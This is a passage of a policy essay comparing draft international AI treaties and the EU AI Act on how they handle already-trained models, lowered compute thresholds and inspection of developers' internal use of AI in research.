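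The best argument for leaving the use of existing models unrestricted is that a treaty would make it harder to test the ideas they produce. At Anthropic, Claude helps people who can test ideas on huge numbers of chips. Under MIRI's draft, any experiment above 10²² FLOP would need approval, and some of the research would be illegal. An AI that proposed a hundred better training methods would be much less useful to someone who could test them only on small models. But some improvements show up even in small experiments.

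This argument makes unrestricted use on small clusters look tolerable for now. It is less reassuring about the leading developers, who have the best models, thousands of skilled staff and data centers full of chips. Scher and colleagues relied on models *not obviously* being capable enough, but by late 2026 informed people could reasonably believe that the best models were capable enough. A treaty drafted today should at least restrict how these companies use existing models in AI research, even if it exempted hospitals and universities.

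### Watching how developers use their own models

Such a rule would apply to a handful of companies, so inspectors would not need to read everyone's prompts. But they would need to work inside those companies because, as Baker and colleagues note, checking public products does not reveal private uses such as unsafe research.

METR's study gives some idea of what inspectors could learn. Anthropic cooperated, but METR did not have unrestricted access to its systems or unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A foreign inspector would probably get less help, particularly from a company whose methods its government saw as a national asset.

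It would therefore be unwise to restrict existing models only once AI had made research, say, twice as fast, because nobody could show convincingly that a company had crossed that line. Tests of the models may not show it either, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. Kaplan points out that the perplexity measure OpenAI favors covers only pretraining, so it would miss improvements that a developer made to an old model through reinforcement learning.

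A simpler rule would forbid developers to use certain models in AI research without permission. Inspectors could check compliance using the companies' logs and code, and employees could report breaches. A small secret project might still go undetected, but a company could hardly hide from its employees that a model was leading a quarter of its research.

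## The same three models under each draft

The drafts differ widely in what they require for existing models, and any rule on how developers use their own models would add to those requirements. Three models illustrate the differences: OpenAI's closed GPT-4 (about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP), the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10²⁴) and GPT-6 Astra, a closed model from 2026 (almost 10²⁷).

In the table, "new training" means training another model of the same size after the treaty takes effect, and the other columns concern the three existing models. "Banned" means banned for companies and universities, even if an international laboratory is exempt. "Regulated" covers licenses, audits and caps. "Not addressed" means the text has no rule, which in practice leaves the act legal. A question mark means the wording also supports another answer. OpenAI's 2023 plan for an agency and the bans on superintelligence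 have no row because they are too general to fill most of the cells.

| Proposal | New training | Modifying | Holding | Running or hosting | Transferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's letter | Banned at Astra's size, otherwise allowed? | Allowed? | Not addressed | Allowed | Not addressed |
| Yudkowsky | Banned | Regulated | Not addressed | Banned on large clusters | Not addressed |
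| PauseAI | Regulated | Regulated | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Miotti and Wasil | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Hausenloy and colleagues (MAGIC) | Banned | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Banned? |
| Bilge | Banned | Banned? | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Trager and colleagues | Regulated | Regulated | Not addressed | Regulated? | Regulated |
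| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Regulated? | Regulated? | Not addressed | Regulated? | Not addressed |
| *A Narrow Path*, with ControlAI's briefs | Regulated | Regulated | Regulated? | Regulated | Regulated? |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Regulated | Regulated? | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Banned | Regulated | Allowed | Allowed | Not addressed |

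### Surprising and disputed cells

The 2023 letter would pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, so whether a laboratory could train another DeepSeek-V3 during the pause depends on the measure of power. V3 used about a seventh of GPT-4's training compute, which would allow it, but scores higher than GPT-4 on the MMLU exam, which would rule it out. Modifying Astra gets a question mark because even safety training might count as training a system more powerful than GPT-4.

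V3 might also be under the strictest limit in the table, because DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and Miotti and Wasil count only 32-bit operations. MIRI's draft counts either the total number of operations or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot get under the limit by using numbers with fewer bits.

Under Bilge's treaty, OpenAI could keep running Astra, which was trained with about 40 times as much compute as the joint laboratory may ever use. The laboratory is meant to lead the world in advanced AI and replace companies such as OpenAI, but it would start far behind OpenAI.

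Most drafts treat the three models alike once they exist, despite their different abilities. Cass-Beggs and colleagues' draft is the main exception. Its scientific commission would probably put GPT-4 in a low risk tier and might put Astra in the tier where only a joint laboratory may run a model. OpenAI would then have to switch Astra off but could keep offering GPT-4. Most people would want to restrict the models in roughly that order. Trager and colleagues' license could fail to distinguish between the models, since a strict regulator would have to refuse all three.

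The question mark in MAGIC's row comes from the single word "nonproliferation". ControlAI's row has a question mark for holding because the regulator can delete a system.

The last cell in MIRI's row is the most surprising, because no article would forbid OpenAI from publishing Astra's weights the day after the agreement took effect. Article VIII does forbid publishing banned research, so an engineer could be breaking the law by posting a paper on a better way to train models, but not by posting Astra itself. Article I bans activities that materially advance toward superintelligence, but only "as described in this Agreement", and the agreement describes no limit on releasing weights. Many old models are already public, but that doesn't justify letting companies release the closed ones too.

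### Verbs, possession and transition

All eleven proposals restrict training another model as large as Astra. Five (the letter, Yudkowsky, PauseAI, MAGIC and MIRI) mainly limit training. The other six mainly limit development, and several also limit deployment. "Development" and "deployment" are the terms that most need a definition.

Only Miotti and Wasil's draft forbids possessing a model. Eight drafts have no rule on holding weights, and seven have none on transferring them. These gaps are odd because publishing weights is the only act on the list that nobody can undo.

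No draft gives the owner of an existing model a deadline to comply. MIRI's rule on retraining older models comes closest to a transitional clause, but it imposes no duty on someone who leaves the model unchanged. The same draft has a full transition for chips. States have 120 days to find and register every large cluster, must update the register every 90 days, and must have officials watch and certify the destruction of any chip they scrap. Scher and colleagues left weights out of this transition because they thought a recall could not work.

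In four of the eleven drafts, the treatment of existing models looks deliberate. The Future of Life Institute ruled out a ban on systems already on the market, and MIRI's drafters explain their choice in their commentary. Cass-Beggs and colleagues wrote their tiers for existing models as well as proposed ones, and ControlAI wanted a regulator that could shut a model down. These drafts also have gaps that look accidental. For example, the framework convention has no rule on stored weights.

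The results of the other seven proposals seem to come mostly from loose drafting, because their drafters were thinking about the next model, although Barten exempted the AI of 2024 on purpose. Loose drafting made some proposals stricter than intended and others more lenient. Miotti and Wasil would take GPT-4 away from its users, while Scholefield and colleagues would leave a model on sale after it failed an audit.

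A draft that doesn't address existing models can also end up treating them the same way as a draft that does so deliberately, as happens with GPT-4 under the MAGIC proposal and MIRI's draft. The weakness of a rule that nobody chose deliberately becomes apparent when circumstances change, and most drafters expect at least the threshold to be lowered.

### When a threshold falls

Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold, so proposals generally provide for periodic revision, as Scholefield and colleagues found. They cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who think revisions may be needed as often as every couple of months. A body that met every two months would have to cut the threshold by about 17 percent each time to keep pace with a threefold improvement each year.

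Suppose that Miotti and Wasil's treaty is in force and a company trains a model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP. This is under the Moratorium Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the company follows all the required safeguards. It sells a copy to a hospital. A few months later, the states lower the threshold to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP at their yearly conference.

Article II bans possession of any system above the Moratorium Threshold and does not refer to the threshold that applied during training. Once the new threshold takes effect, the hospital and the company would both hold a banned system without having done anything new, and they would have to delete it. Under a ban on training alone, the company could not train another model of that size, but both could keep the one they had.

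Any model eventually becomes illegal under a possession rule if the threshold keeps falling. If it falls by a factor of three each year, a model trained with a tenth of the original limit stays legal for about two years. Llama 2 70B, at about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, would become illegal at the first cut. After two cuts the threshold would be about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which would outlaw at least 200 models that were legal when the treaty began, based on mid-2025 counts.

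The reason for lowering the threshold hardly applies to these models. States lower it because new models can do more with the same compute, but the hospital's model has not improved. After two years, a company could legally use 10²³ FLOP to train a new model about as capable as an old one trained with 9 × 10²³. The hospital would have to delete its model and could then buy an equally capable replacement. The one good argument for including old models is that people may find better ways to use them, such as new prompting techniques. But prompting is only part of the progress that lowering the threshold is meant to offset.

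Article III of the treaty provides for a review of the thresholds at least once a year but does not specify how states vote on a new figure or when it takes effect. States have not yet created the agency that would adjust the thresholds. The ban also works through national law, so if the threshold changed, a state whose statute named 10²⁴ would be in breach until its parliament amended it.

A state that objected would have few ways to leave the treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but Finke quotes the condition that the parties must not have foreseen the change, and they foresaw this one in Article III. The state could withdraw under the treaty's terms, but that takes six months, and the lower threshold might already apply by then.

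Deletion is also harder to reverse. If states later raised the limit, as Finke imagines, the owners of deleted models would have to train them again, whereas under a training rule the old models would still exist.

### The same change under Bilge's treaty and MIRI's draft

*Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter whose design resembles Bilge's treaty, asks for compute thresholds "with a procedure to lower these over time". A threefold cut to Bilge's threshold, above which only the laboratory may develop models, would lower it from 10²³ to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. A company with a model trained at 8 × 10²² FLOP could keep it and sell access to it, because Bilge's treaty restricts development. But if fine-tuning counts as development, the company could no longer update the model, even to fix a security flaw.

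The letter's "Safe APIs" depend on a test of capabilities. That test would not change when the compute threshold fell, so a weak old model could stay available. A capability test seems a better basis for a rule on use than the amount of compute used to train the model years earlier.

Article IV of MIRI's draft bans training runs, so even an emergency cut would not affect a model whose training had finished. An emergency cut lasts thirty days unless the United States and China approve it.

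A lower limit could also stop a run in progress. Suppose inspectors had approved a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP and the company had completed 5 × 10²³ when the limit fell to 3 × 10²³. The state would have to halt the run. The company could keep and use the partly trained model, and could probably resume training if the emergency change lapsed after thirty days. The draft has no rule on who pays for the idle chips.

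In two places MIRI's draft does work like a ban on possession:

- **Chip clusters.** A university can run DeepSeek-V3 on twelve H100s without registering them, because the limit is sixteen. If the limit fell to eight, the university would overnight own a cluster that belongs in a declared facility. The 120 days for moving clusters run from the date the agreement took effect, so a later change comes with no grace period. The university could give up four chips, but V3 at one byte per weight does not fit on the remaining eight.
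- **Withdrawal.** Under Article XV, a departing state must become unable to deploy systems "above the Agreement thresholds". Each time the thresholds fall, this covers more models, including some that the state's companies trained with the inspectors' written approval.

Adding one sentence to Miotti and Wasil's treaty could solve the hospital's problem: *A system is judged by the Moratorium Threshold in force when its training ended or, if it is older than this Treaty, by the initial threshold.* The hospital could then keep its model, while GPT-4 would remain banned. However, companies would hurry to finish their largest training runs before each conference in Geneva. States could reduce this rush by applying any lower limit on *training* from the day someone proposes it.

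### A transitional clause in force

The European Union's AI Act shows that legislators can deal with existing models in a few lines. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under Article 111(3), providers that had put a model on the EU market before that date must "take the necessary steps" to comply by 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would change other parts of Article 111 but not this paragraph, so the 2027 deadline appears to stand.

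OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, so both companies have until August 2027 to comply. Astra came out in 2026 and had to comply from the start. The Act places these duties on the provider, so a university that only keeps a copy of V3 does not have them.

The clause works partly because the Act asks for things a company can still do after training, such as writing documentation and assessing risks. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, providers of older models need not retrain them to undo what the providers did earlier if that is impossible, but they must disclose and justify the gaps. Trager and colleagues' license would need a similar allowance before any of the three models could qualify.

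Article 111 also exempts many high-risk AI systems already on the market until someone significantly changes their design (paragraph 2). A treaty could treat old models the same way, but it would have to define a significant change. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models offer one possible measure. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For V3, that is about 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times MIRI's cap on post-training. MIRI's draft is also stricter because it forbids exceeding the cap, while exceeding the EU threshold only brings new duties.

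Article 111(3) would help much less if the EU lowered a threshold. The Commission can change the systemic-risk threshold. If it cut the threshold from 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, V3 would be above the new limit, but DeepSeek would still have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would also be above the limit, but it was released on 5 August 2025, three days too late for the grace period. OpenAI would have two weeks to notify the Commission and no extra time for the other duties.

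This gap is a nuisance under a law that imposes paperwork and safety checks, but under a treaty that bans possession it would mean deleting the model. Such a treaty would need a grace period that restarts each time the threshold changes, for example two years from the day a lower threshold first covers a model, with an exception for any model the agency finds dangerous to run.
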